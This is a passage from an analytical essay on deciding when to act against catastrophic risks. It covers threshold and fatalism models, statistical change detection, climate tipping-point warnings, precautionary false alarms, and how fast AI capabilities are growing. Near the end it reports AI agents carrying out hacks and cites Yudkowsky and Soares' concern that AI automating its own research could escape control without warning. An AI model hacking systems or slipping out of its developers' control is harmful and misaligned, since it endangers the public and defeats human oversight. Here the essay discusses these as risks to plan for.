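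Even that is probably too optimistic. Liski and Salanié assume a constant hazard rate to keep the mathematics manageable, which means that once the threshold is crossed, a catastrophe that has not yet happened is as likely to strike in the first year as in any later one. But an ocean current or an ice sheet takes time to fail, so the first decades without a collapse are very weak evidence of safety.

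The legacy also depends on how fast the stock grew. If the stock climbed steadily to its present level over ten years, with the same $F$ and an average delay of 20 years, the legacy is about 16 percent. If the same climb took 100 years, the legacy is about 5 percent, because most of the dangerous steps happened long enough ago for their effects to have appeared. People therefore have less evidence that the current level of a fast-growing danger is safe, even if they have measured it perfectly.

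### Fatalism and caution

It might seem obvious that a higher legacy calls for more caution, but in the model this depends on whether a smaller stock would make the catastrophe less severe. Let $D$ be the damage if the catastrophe strikes, $D'$ the extra damage caused by one more unit of the stock, and $\rho$ the chance that one more unit crosses the threshold if nobody has crossed it yet. Apart from a factor that discounts for the delay, the expected cost of raising the stock by one unit above its previous record is

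$$(1-\pi)\,\rho D + \pi D'$$

Raising the stock further risks setting off the whole catastrophe if the threshold is still ahead, but can only worsen the damage if the threshold has already been crossed. When $D'$ is smaller than $\rho D$, a higher legacy therefore lowers the expected harm from going further. A planner who suspects that it is too late should then let the stock rise more, a result Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

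In one pandemic simulation, a planner stops at 50 infections (in the model's units) if sure that no catastrophe is under way, and at 110 if sure that one is coming. In a version about carbon emissions, a high enough legacy makes it optimal to keep emitting without limit, which is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

The opposite happens when the damage depends strongly on the stock. In another simulation, the planner starts with 230 infections and imposes a complete lockdown even if the legacy is only 10 percent, so that fewer people are infected if the health system collapses. As time passes without a collapse, the planner relaxes the lockdown and infections return to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the level to which infections return. The best policy at 230 infections therefore depends on how infections reached that level.

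Liski and Salanié use the model to explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that nobody could contain the virus and that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. Liski and Salanié interpret his argument as reflecting a belief in a high legacy, and the early restrictions in Finland and Norway as reflecting a belief in a low one. Excess deaths in these countries were comparable over the three pandemic years.

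This explanation is only partly convincing. In the model, a high legacy justifies leniency only when the damage hardly depends on the number of infections. But in that case, a planner who starts with few infections never drives them down, whatever the legacy. A low legacy calls for a lower ceiling on infections, but that doesn't fully explain early suppression.

Fatalism also depends on the strong assumption that the planner can't slow or stop the catastrophe once the stock has crossed the threshold. If cutting the stock quickly might still help, a high legacy is a reason to hurry.

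### Catastrophes that effort cannot prevent

Older models of pollution show a similar disagreement. In some, the risk of a catastrophe justifies polluting more, and de Zeeuw and Zemel explain why in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*. In their own model, emissions bring economic benefits but add to a slowly decaying stock of pollution. The damage rises with the square of the stock. At some unpredictable moment, the damage from any given amount of pollution jumps permanently to a higher level.

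The possibility that pollution will suddenly become more harmful is always a reason to pollute less, even if nothing can change the chance of that happening. Pollution lasts, so what people emit today may still be there when it becomes more harmful.

The "doomsday" models that de Zeeuw and Zemel criticise assume instead that the catastrophe ends all economic activity, so everything after it has a value of zero. If the hazard rate is constant, it is simply added to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent and a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the future is discounted at 5 percent. Later harm from pollution then counts for less because nobody may be left to suffer it, so the best policy in these models is to pollute more.

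The table applies the formulas of de Zeeuw and Zemel to one example. The discount rate is 4 percent, the pollution decays at 2 percent a year, and the damage coefficient jumps from 0.001 to 0.004 in the model's units. The best long-run level of pollution without any risk of a jump is set to 100.

| Situation | Best long-run pollution |
|---|---|
| No risk | 100 |
| 1 percent a year chance that damage quadruples | 88 |
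| 1 percent a year chance of doomsday | 107 |
| Damage has already quadrupled | 42 |

The same annual probability of disaster raises pollution by 7 percent in the doomsday model but lowers it by 12 percent in the other. Doomsday is the worse event, but a cleaner planet is no better off after it than a dirty one and has more to lose. In a doomsday model, the catastrophe can even count as an improvement if pollution is so bad that life before it has negative value, so de Zeeuw and Zemel warn against relying on such models to design policy.

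The results change when pollution affects the hazard rate. In the model with a jump in damage, people then have a second reason to pollute less. If the hazard rate rises steeply enough with pollution, the best level of pollution is lower before the jump than after it, because polluting less can still prevent the jump. In a doomsday model, higher discounting favors more pollution, while the desire to avoid the catastrophe favors less. The second effect is larger if the hazard rate depends strongly enough on pollution.

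The argument for giving up therefore applies only to a catastrophe whose probability people can't influence much. Anyone who makes that argument about a particular danger needs evidence that people have so little influence over it, and the size of the catastrophe is not such evidence. Human extinction would resemble a doomsday in these models, but if an intervention can lower the hazard rate, it is more valuable because everything is at stake.

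### Preparing for the damage

When people can no longer prevent a catastrophe, they can still adapt by reducing the damage it will do. Guillerminet and Tol (2008), in *Decision making under catastrophic risk and learning*, study this for the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, whose collapse would raise sea levels by 5 to 6 metres. In their model, a planner decides each year for a century whether to adopt a climate policy or wait, and severe floods make further severe floods more likely, as they would if the ice sheet had begun to collapse.

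In the worst case, with a catastrophe every year, the planner adopts the policy in year 59. Without the possibility of collapse, the planner adopts it in year 85, so the risk brings action forward by 26 years. But Guillerminet and Tol conclude that once a collapse is certain, emissions should be cut less to free up resources for adaptation.

The direction of these results is more credible than the dates. If the economy doesn't grow, for example, the policy starts in year 46 instead of year 59. The main version of the model also treats cutting emissions and building dikes as a single policy, so it doesn't directly test the move from one to the other.

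In de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, people have to pay for adaptation before the jump in damage, without knowing when the jump will come. They should pay at once if adaptation is cheap enough, and never if it is too expensive. In between, they should wait until pollution reaches a certain level, because adaptation is worth more when there is more pollution. The prospect of adapting also makes it optimal to emit more, even before anyone has paid for it.

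Iceland's planning for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation is adaptation of this kind. If the circulation has already crossed the threshold, cutting emissions can no longer prevent the collapse, though it would still limit other damage from warming. Food reserves and secure shipping would then matter more, and Iceland would still need to have them ready before the collapse.

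## What a stable trend is and how long it takes to recognise one

People who advise waiting often mean waiting until a trend is stable, but "stable" can mean three things. A level is stable if the quantity stays about the same. A growth rate is stable if the quantity changes by the same proportion in every period. A technology is stable if people keep using the same kind, so that what researchers learned about its dangers last year still applies this year.

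A trend can be stable in one of these senses and not in the others. The number of cars can grow fivefold while the petrol engine and what it emits hardly change. Sales of a drug can hold steady while its maker replaces the active ingredient. A danger that doubles every four months never has a stable level, but a planner who knows the doubling time can still use the lead-time rule to work out when to start.

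A stable level can hide a growing danger. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains that a shallow lake can be clear and full of plants or murky with algae under the same external conditions. According to *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts*, an ecosystem under growing pressure may provide much the same services until it passes a threshold, then change suddenly in a way that is hard to reverse. Years of clear water are therefore weak evidence that a lake is safe, and the amount of nutrients running into it may be a better guide.

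### Adding up the evidence for a change

Even a trend that has been stable for decades can end, and people need time to notice. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys work on it. Observations arrive one at a time. They follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

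The statistician E. S. Page introduced the standard method for detecting a change, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test, in 1954. For each new observation, the monitor calculates how many times more likely it would be after the change than before, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. The result is positive if the observation suggests a change and negative if it doesn't. The monitor adds it to a running score, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so that a long quiet period can't cancel out evidence that arrives later. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed threshold.

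Suppose the observations follow a bell curve and the monitor is looking for a rise of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much observations scatter. An observation that lies $x$ standard deviations above the old average then adds $x - 0.5$ to the score. If the first five values of $x$ are 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 2.0, the score goes 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.7. With a bar of 2, the alarm sounds at the fifth observation.

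A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but longer delays. Xie and colleagues show this with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little for anyone to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the test detects the change 60 observations after it happens. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

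Shiryaev assumed that a change has a fixed chance of happening in each period. His rule is to keep updating the probability that the change has already happened, and to sound the alarm when this probability is high enough. If the assumptions are right, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. But the rule requires an advance estimate of how often such changes happen, which is difficult to make for a danger that has never occurred.

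Lorden (1971) avoided that assumption. He considered every method whose false alarms are at least a given time apart on average, and compared their worst-case average delays. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first theory of this kind. Lorden proved that Page's test approaches the best possible performance as false alarms become very rare. Moustakides showed in 1986 that it is exactly the best by Lorden's measure at any false-alarm rate. The long delays below are therefore a limit of the data, and a better test wouldn't remove them.

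### How long detection takes

After a real change, the score rises by an average amount $I$ per observation. This is the information per observation, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score needs about $b/I$ observations to reach a bar of $b$. False alarms become exponentially rarer as the bar rises, so an average time $T$ between them calls for a bar of about $\ln T$. This gives the approximation

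$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln T}{I}$$

When the average of a bell curve shifts by $\theta$ standard deviations, each observation provides $I = \theta^2/2$ units of information. With one false alarm per 1,000 observations, $\ln T$ is about 6.9. A shift of half a standard deviation provides 0.125 units per observation, so detecting it takes about 55 observations. A shift of a full standard deviation provides 0.5 units per observation, so detecting it takes about 14.

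The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) calculates the worst-case average delays numerically. The table compares these delays with the formula's.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Formula, one false alarm per 1,000 | Calculated delay, one per 1,000 | Calculated delay, one per 10,000 |
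|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 31 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 1,382 | 243 | 605 |

The formula gives delays that are too long because it sets the threshold higher than necessary. For the shift of half a standard deviation, a threshold of about 4.3 is enough, instead of 6.9. The formula is much better at predicting how much extra caution lengthens the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 observations for this shift, according to both the formula and the exact calculation. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula is too inaccurate to use.

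A delay of 31 observations is about two and a half years with monthly data and three decades with yearly data. Measuring more often helps only if each measurement adds something new, because the calculations assume that the observations are independent. Today's reading of an ocean current, for example, largely repeats yesterday's. The basic test also requires the monitor to know what the data will look like after the change. Xie and colleagues describe versions that test for many possible changes at once, though these take more computation.

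A change in a growth rate is especially slow to detect. Suppose a danger has been doubling every 12 months, and the doubling time then falls to 6 months. If monthly growth fluctuates randomly with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, the acceleration raises average monthly growth by half a standard deviation. If planners accept one false alarm per 1,000 months, they detect the change after 31 months on average. By then the danger has grown about 35-fold, rather than the sixfold growth they expected from the old trend. If they instead accept one false alarm every 50 months, they detect the change after about 11 months, when the danger has grown to 3.4 times its original size.

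### Setting the bar

One false alarm per 1,000 observations is only a convention. The right rate depends on what the two errors cost. Suppose that a false alarm costs $F$, that each month of delay after a real change costs $D$, and that a real change comes after $M$ months on average. The monitor can then expect $M/T$ false alarms before the change, so the two errors together cost about

$$\frac{FM}{T} + \frac{D \ln T}{I}$$

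This is lowest when

$$T = \frac{FMI}{D}$$

and the bar should be about the logarithm of that figure. It should be higher if false alarms are expensive or real changes are rare, and lower if delay is expensive.

Suppose that a false alarm causes a loss of 20 units and each month of delay in detecting a real change causes a loss of 1. Suppose also that the change comes after 400 months on average and is a shift of half a standard deviation. The best setting for the monitor then gives one false alarm every 1,000 months on average. If each month of delay causes a loss of 10 instead, the best setting gives one every 100 months. This cuts the average delay from 31 months to 14. It also produces an average of four false alarms for every real change, so a warning system can be set correctly even when most of its alarms are false.

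This calculation leaves out two things that matter for catastrophic risks. False alarms may become more harmful as they accumulate, because people stop responding to them. And if there is a threshold ahead, delay may do little harm until the threshold is crossed, when the harm becomes catastrophic. A planner with some idea of how much time is left should set the bar for raising an alarm low enough that the detection delay and the response lag fit into that time, and accept the resulting false alarms.

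### How long the peace must last

When events are rare, even a large change can take generations to confirm. No war on the scale of the Second World War has broken out since 1945, and scholars disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a lasting change or luck. Clauset (2018) asked how much longer the peace would have to last to count as a statistical trend, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) restates his result.

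Clauset simulated many histories in which the processes that produce wars never change. He then extended the post-war pattern, with a new large war every 12.8 years on average, past the end of his data in 2003. The pattern had to continue for another 100 years before 95 percent of the simulated histories contained more large wars than the extended record. Even if no large war happened after 2003, the peace would become statistically significant only a few decades sooner.

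The delay formula shows why this takes so long. If the rate of large wars halved, for example, from one every 6.4 years to one every 12.8, each year would provide only about 0.024 units of information, a fifth as much as an observation after a shift of half a standard deviation. At a false-alarm rate of one per 1,000 years, the formula gives a delay of almost 300 years. Even if the true delay were half that, about 150 years, nobody alive when the rate changed would live to see the change confirmed.

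According to *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb found that armed conflicts are so far apart in time that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically significant. The sizes of wars are also heavy-tailed, and for some heavy-tailed quantities the average never settles, however much data people collect.

Other researchers think the data do show a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites a study that identified 1950 and 1965 as possible turning points for wars between states, and two studies of a broader set of wars that found a turning point around 1950. But one of these also found possible turning points in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. When several dates fit, the record is probably too short to establish that any of them was a lasting break.

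Even if the world did become more peaceful in 1945, Clauset's test would not confirm it until about 2100, so his result doesn't show that the peace is an accident. A government deciding how much to spend on defence can't wait that long, and a 95 percent standard doesn't reflect how much harm its errors would do. The government has to act on a probability, as in the inequality $p > C/L$.

### Warnings of a coming collapse

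The tests above detect a change after it has happened. Ecologists and climate scientists also look for signs that a change is coming. When a system approaches a threshold, the forces that hold it in place often weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Scientists call this critical slowing down. It makes the system's fluctuations larger and raises their autocorrelation, meaning that each measurement is more like the one before.

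Such a signal is useful only if managers still have time to prevent the collapse, as *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* emphasises. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) studied this in a model of a fishery that could collapse because of too much angling or too much building along the shore. The signals rose sharply only once the collapse had begun, which was often too late. Managers could sometimes still stop it by quickly cutting back on angling, but restoring a shoreline takes much longer, so they had to start that well before the collapse. Whether a warning comes early enough therefore depends on how quickly the remedy works. The signals may not even be reliable in real lakes, according to *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

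*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* uses signals of this kind to estimate that the circulation will collapse between 2037 and 2109, and it calculates how much data they require. With the values it fits to the Atlantic, a 50-year record is long enough to detect that the fluctuations are growing only from about 60 years before the threshold. In the last 20 years before the threshold, a random fluctuation could cause the collapse in less time than it takes to collect such a record. That leaves about 40 years in which the warning is useful, even if the model is right.

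Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method behind this estimate on artificial data from a system that cannot collapse. The method still produced a collapse date every time, because it assumes a collapse is coming. They then applied it to the Atlantic using other records of sea surface temperature, which fill the gaps in old measurements differently. The date moved from the 2000s to the 3000s, and other ways of inferring the current's strength from temperatures moved it beyond 4700. Once they allowed for uncertainty in the observations, the possible dates ran from 2050 to never.

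Ben-Yami and colleagues report that warning signs of a less stable Atlantic circulation remain statistically significant after allowing for errors in the data. Detecting a loss of stability requires fewer assumptions than predicting when the circulation will collapse, which also depends on how the pressure on it will change. The method for predicting the date assumes that this pressure rises at a constant rate, which would be true of carbon dioxide's warming effect only in an extreme scenario with no effort to limit emissions.

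Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, doubts that even the signals will come in time. They work when a system changes slowly enough to stay close to equilibrium, but people are now changing the climate about as fast as most of its parts can respond, or faster. When Lohmann pushed a simple model quickly past its threshold, the clearest signals appeared long after the threshold, only just before the collapse. Lohmann found them by comparing 10,000 simulations, and they would be much weaker in the single record we have of the Earth.

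A genuine signal also doesn't show what will happen next. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet show stable states in which only the north or only the south has melted, so a warning might precede a partial collapse or a total one. Scientists need a realistic model of the ice sheet to find out which, but the signals were appealing because they were supposed to work without one. Lohmann calls this a catch-22. Scientists also can't check the method against earlier collapses caused by modern emissions, because none has been observed.

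A late warning can still have some value. Lohmann notes that a system may stay near its old state for a while after crossing the threshold, and that reversing the pressure quickly enough could bring it back. But nobody can predict how long that period will last. A government that waits for scientists to give it a reliable collapse date before cutting emissions may never get one, or may get one only when the collapse is under way.

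### How often regulators act on a false alarm

How low to set the threshold for acting depends partly on how many false alarms it would produce in practice. Critics of the precautionary principle, including Sunstein and Graham, argue that acting on weak evidence leads governments to regulate minor or imaginary risks and lose the benefits of whatever they restrict. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim on 88 alleged false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review that the European Environment Agency published in 2013.

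Hansen and Tickner collected the cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few works. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (which they set at 67 percent or more), that the risk didn't exist. Where they could, they relied on reviews by international and national scientific bodies.

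Only four of the 88 cases met this standard: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions concerning saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. About a third of the cases were real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence wasn't strong enough to decide. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, and that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

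The review is good evidence that critics have overstated their list, but four in 88 isn't the rate at which regulators make mistakes, because the 88 are cases that somebody had called mistakes rather than a sample of all precautionary regulations. The figure also counts undecided cases in the regulators' favour. Among the alarms that somebody acted on and that proved either real or false, roughly one in eight was false. Some cases may stay undecided because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

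The definition also leaves out rules that respond excessively to real but small risks, which are a large part of what the critics object to. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although an American government assessment found no known harm to most forests. That damage doesn't settle whether the controls were worth their cost. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution to businesses worried about short-term costs and to scientists who demand very strong evidence. This may explain some of the opposition, but it doesn't show that particular rules were worthwhile.

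The comparison with missed dangers has a similar weakness. The agency's first volume of case studies, from 2001, contained only warnings that governments had failed to act on. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution and received none that they considered suitable. Neither collection is a random sample, so they can't establish how many false alarms a government should expect for each danger it catches. The harm from a false alarm also varies. The four that Hansen and Tickner confirmed mostly cost money, but the measures against swine flu killed some people and took resources away from other health risks.

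## The argument that a fast-moving technology never becomes stable enough

Collingridge thought that people come to understand a technology eventually, though often too late to change it cheaply. A more pessimistic argument is that nobody ever understands a fast-moving technology well enough, because it has changed again by the time anyone has studied it. The argument has three premises:

1. Good interventions need a target that stays the same while people study it and write rules for it.
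2. The technology changes too fast for that.
3. It will be changing just as fast at any later date when people could intervene.

If all three are true, waiting for the technology to settle is pointless, but it doesn't follow that people should act now. If good interventions need a stable technology and the technology never stabilizes, no intervention will be good, early or late. Anyone who wants to act anyway has to find interventions that work while the technology keeps changing.

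### Measuring something that keeps moving

A simple model makes the argument more exact. Suppose researchers want to know a quantity that drifts, such as how good the best AI systems are at some dangerous task. In each period the quantity takes a random step up or down, with variance $q$ (the square of the standard deviation). The researchers then measure it once, with an error of variance 1. Both the steps and the errors follow bell curves.

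Let $P$ be the variance of the researchers' best estimate just after a measurement. By the next period the quantity has moved, so the variance has grown to $P + q$. Combining the old estimate with a new measurement reduces it to

$$\frac{P+q}{P+q+1}$$

The researchers stop making progress when this equals $P$, so that each measurement only makes up for the latest drift. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}$$

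which is about 0.10 for $q = 0.01$ and 0.62 for $q = 1$. The table shows how the variance falls for researchers who know nothing before the first measurement.

| Measurements so far | No drift | $q = 0.01$ | $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

When the quantity drifts quickly, researchers learn almost nothing new about its current level after the third measurement, so a government that waits for a better estimate will never get one. When it drifts slowly, waiting stops being useful after about 20 periods.

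Drift adds more error when a government acts on the estimate after a delay. If a law takes effect ten periods after the last measurement, the variance grows by $10q$. That raises it from 0.10 to 0.20 if the drift is slow, but from 0.62 to 10.6 if it is fast. For a fast-changing technology, a long delay in responding is therefore a much bigger problem than too little study beforehand.

But the limit applies only to the thing that drifts. If a fact is fixed, the variance keeps falling towards zero, as in the column without drift. A growth rate can be a fixed fact even when the level keeps moving. Suppose that the quantity rises by the same average amount each period, on top of its random steps. Researchers can estimate this amount by dividing the total rise by the number of periods, $n$, and the variance of their estimate is

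$$\frac{q}{n} + \frac{2}{n^2}$$

With $q = 1$, this is 0.12 after ten periods and 0.01 after a hundred. The researchers never know the level precisely, but they eventually learn how fast it is rising, and the lead-time rule depends on that rate.

Whether a class of systems is dangerous at all can also be a fixed fact, and a single case may be enough to establish it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were behind several high-profile hacks in 2026. That is enough to conclude that such agents can hack, even while AI is still changing. Newer models may be safer or more dangerous, but they can't make that conclusion false. However, what researchers learn about one class may not apply to a new kind of system.

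### Does AI change too fast to study?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated how quickly the horizon doubles.

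The last column of the table shows how far below a dangerous horizon a response would have to start if it takes 24 months to work. The figures come from applying the lead-time rule to the new doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 1/13 of the dangerous level |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1/48 |
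| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1/300 |

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which models are included. Someone who plans with the rate since 2019 would start responding about 20 times too late if the rate since 2024 is the right one. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made progress look faster. METR had also timed human experts on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

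The level of the time horizons is less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which takes only about three and a half months at the rate since 2024. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

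METR's experience also supports the claim that AI changes faster than people can study it. In May 2026, just over three months after introducing the larger set of tasks, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It didn't publish an update with much longer tasks until November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents that update and describes the models as getting harder to measure.

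The models did worse on the new tasks that require judgment. METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to other abilities.

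### A steady rate that may have changed

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, shows a more stable growth rate. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Thirteen models set a new record during the trend period, and none is much more than 2 points, or about two months of progress, from the line.

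AI progress is still hard to plan around. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027. That interval spans more than eight months of progress, although the forecast is for only four months ahead.

The rate was also different before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts later data from earlier data. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was two to three times faster for the reasoning models. But several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools,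 showed no acceleration.

This was a change in both the growth rate and the kind of technology. Someone who had identified a stable trend in early 2024 would soon have been wrong, and the trend may have changed again since. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, with access to unreleased models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. According to The Indian Express, the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research.

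People who can see only the public models take longer to detect this change than the company does, unless the company tells them what it has found. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at those models can argue that the rate hasn't changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of about 1.7 times in the documentation for one of its models, and the newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9.

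The finding is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible after allowing for more than statistical error. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier rate may have been unusually low. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusion.

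Faster progress at one company also doesn't mean the whole field has sped up. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best public models gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. OpenAI was ahead at the start of the second period and Anthropic was ahead at the end, so part of the acceleration may be Anthropic overtaking OpenAI.

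Other evidence suggests that the benchmarks exaggerate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks. He cites data from OpenAI's own research, where the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

The claim that AI changes too fast to study is therefore partly true. AI's abilities improve so quickly that detailed evaluations go out of date within months. The rate of improvement has been steadier, and people can plan with it if they allow for a sudden change. It is less clear whether AI will still be changing this fast in a few years. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. If AI is speeding up its own development, the technology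 may become harder to track.

### Waiting for a lasting paradigm

Some people conclude from this instability that detailed laws should wait. In 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill, Leicht argued in *A Moving Target* that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. Lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate models, finished products or companies, and he argued that the right choice depends on the technical paradigm, meaning the dominant way of building and using AI systems.

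Leicht's main example is the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters first regulated AI systems according to how people used them. When general-purpose models became dominant, the drafters added pre-release obligations for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then began to improve models by giving them more computing power to work on each problem, and to release them in frequent small steps. Neither change fitted the new rules well. Leicht thinks SB 1047, a California bill with similar thresholds that never became law, would have had the same problem.

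Leicht also looks for signs that a paradigm will last, and finds none that he trusts. Knowing who owns the most powerful chips doesn't help much, because the same chips can run almost any kind of AI. Some research breakthroughs become public only after a company has built them into a product. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to observe, but a new paradigm could become dangerous before those effects appear. He concludes that people may not recognise that a paradigm is worth regulating until it is too late.

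This is a good argument against one kind of law, but it also undermines the advice to wait. If no sign of a lasting paradigm can be trusted, nobody can tell when to stop waiting. Leicht acknowledges this and calls for better criteria. He opposed the ban on state laws because AI might require urgent action at any time. He also supports some measures that don't depend on the paradigm, such as protection for whistleblowers, reporting requirements and outside testing, though he thinks they are too small for the problem.

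His examples show that rules go out of date when they depend on how developers build a system. A duty to report serious incidents would still have applied after both changes of paradigm. The AI Act's thresholds for computing power were also only part of a larger law, and officials adjusted them through a code of practice. An outdated rule matters less when lawmakers can easily correct it.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that laws are very hard to correct because companies organise their business around them and some people come to depend on them for work. The rules of a large market can also spread beyond it. A Californian fire-safety rule for furniture became, in practice, the standard across the United States and led to the widespread use of flame retardants that may be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts, which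 apply old principles such as negligence to new facts and learn more from each case.

Courts can keep up with a changing technology in this way, but like the existing tools that Rinehart relies on, they mostly respond to harm that has already happened. After a catastrophe, there may be no chance to correct the law. Dickinson and Frazier do allow for narrow, temporary laws against new risks that affect whole systems, which would include catastrophic risks.

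### Acting before certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects waiting because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains but very similar in structure, and an outside observer couldn't have told from the brains alone which species would walk on the moon. AI developers also can't predict a new model's specific abilities before running it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI might get out of control once it can automate AI research, possibly inside a company and without any earlier accident to warn people.

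They compare humanity to someone running towards the edge of a cliff in the dark. In the model of drifting abilities, even a precise estimate of the current level and how fast it is changing isn't enough, because the distance to the edge is also unknown.

Yudkowsky had argued earlier that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. The idea comes from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which a room slowly filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Seventy-five percent of students who were alone responded, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else can hear it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects no sign of dangerous AI to work this way, because experts will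 always be able to argue about what it means.

Yudkowsky adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Other people have predicted that something was decades away and been right. Yudkowsky argues that a near breakthrough and a distant one look much the same to the people working on them, so the absence of obvious signs is weak evidence that there is plenty of time.

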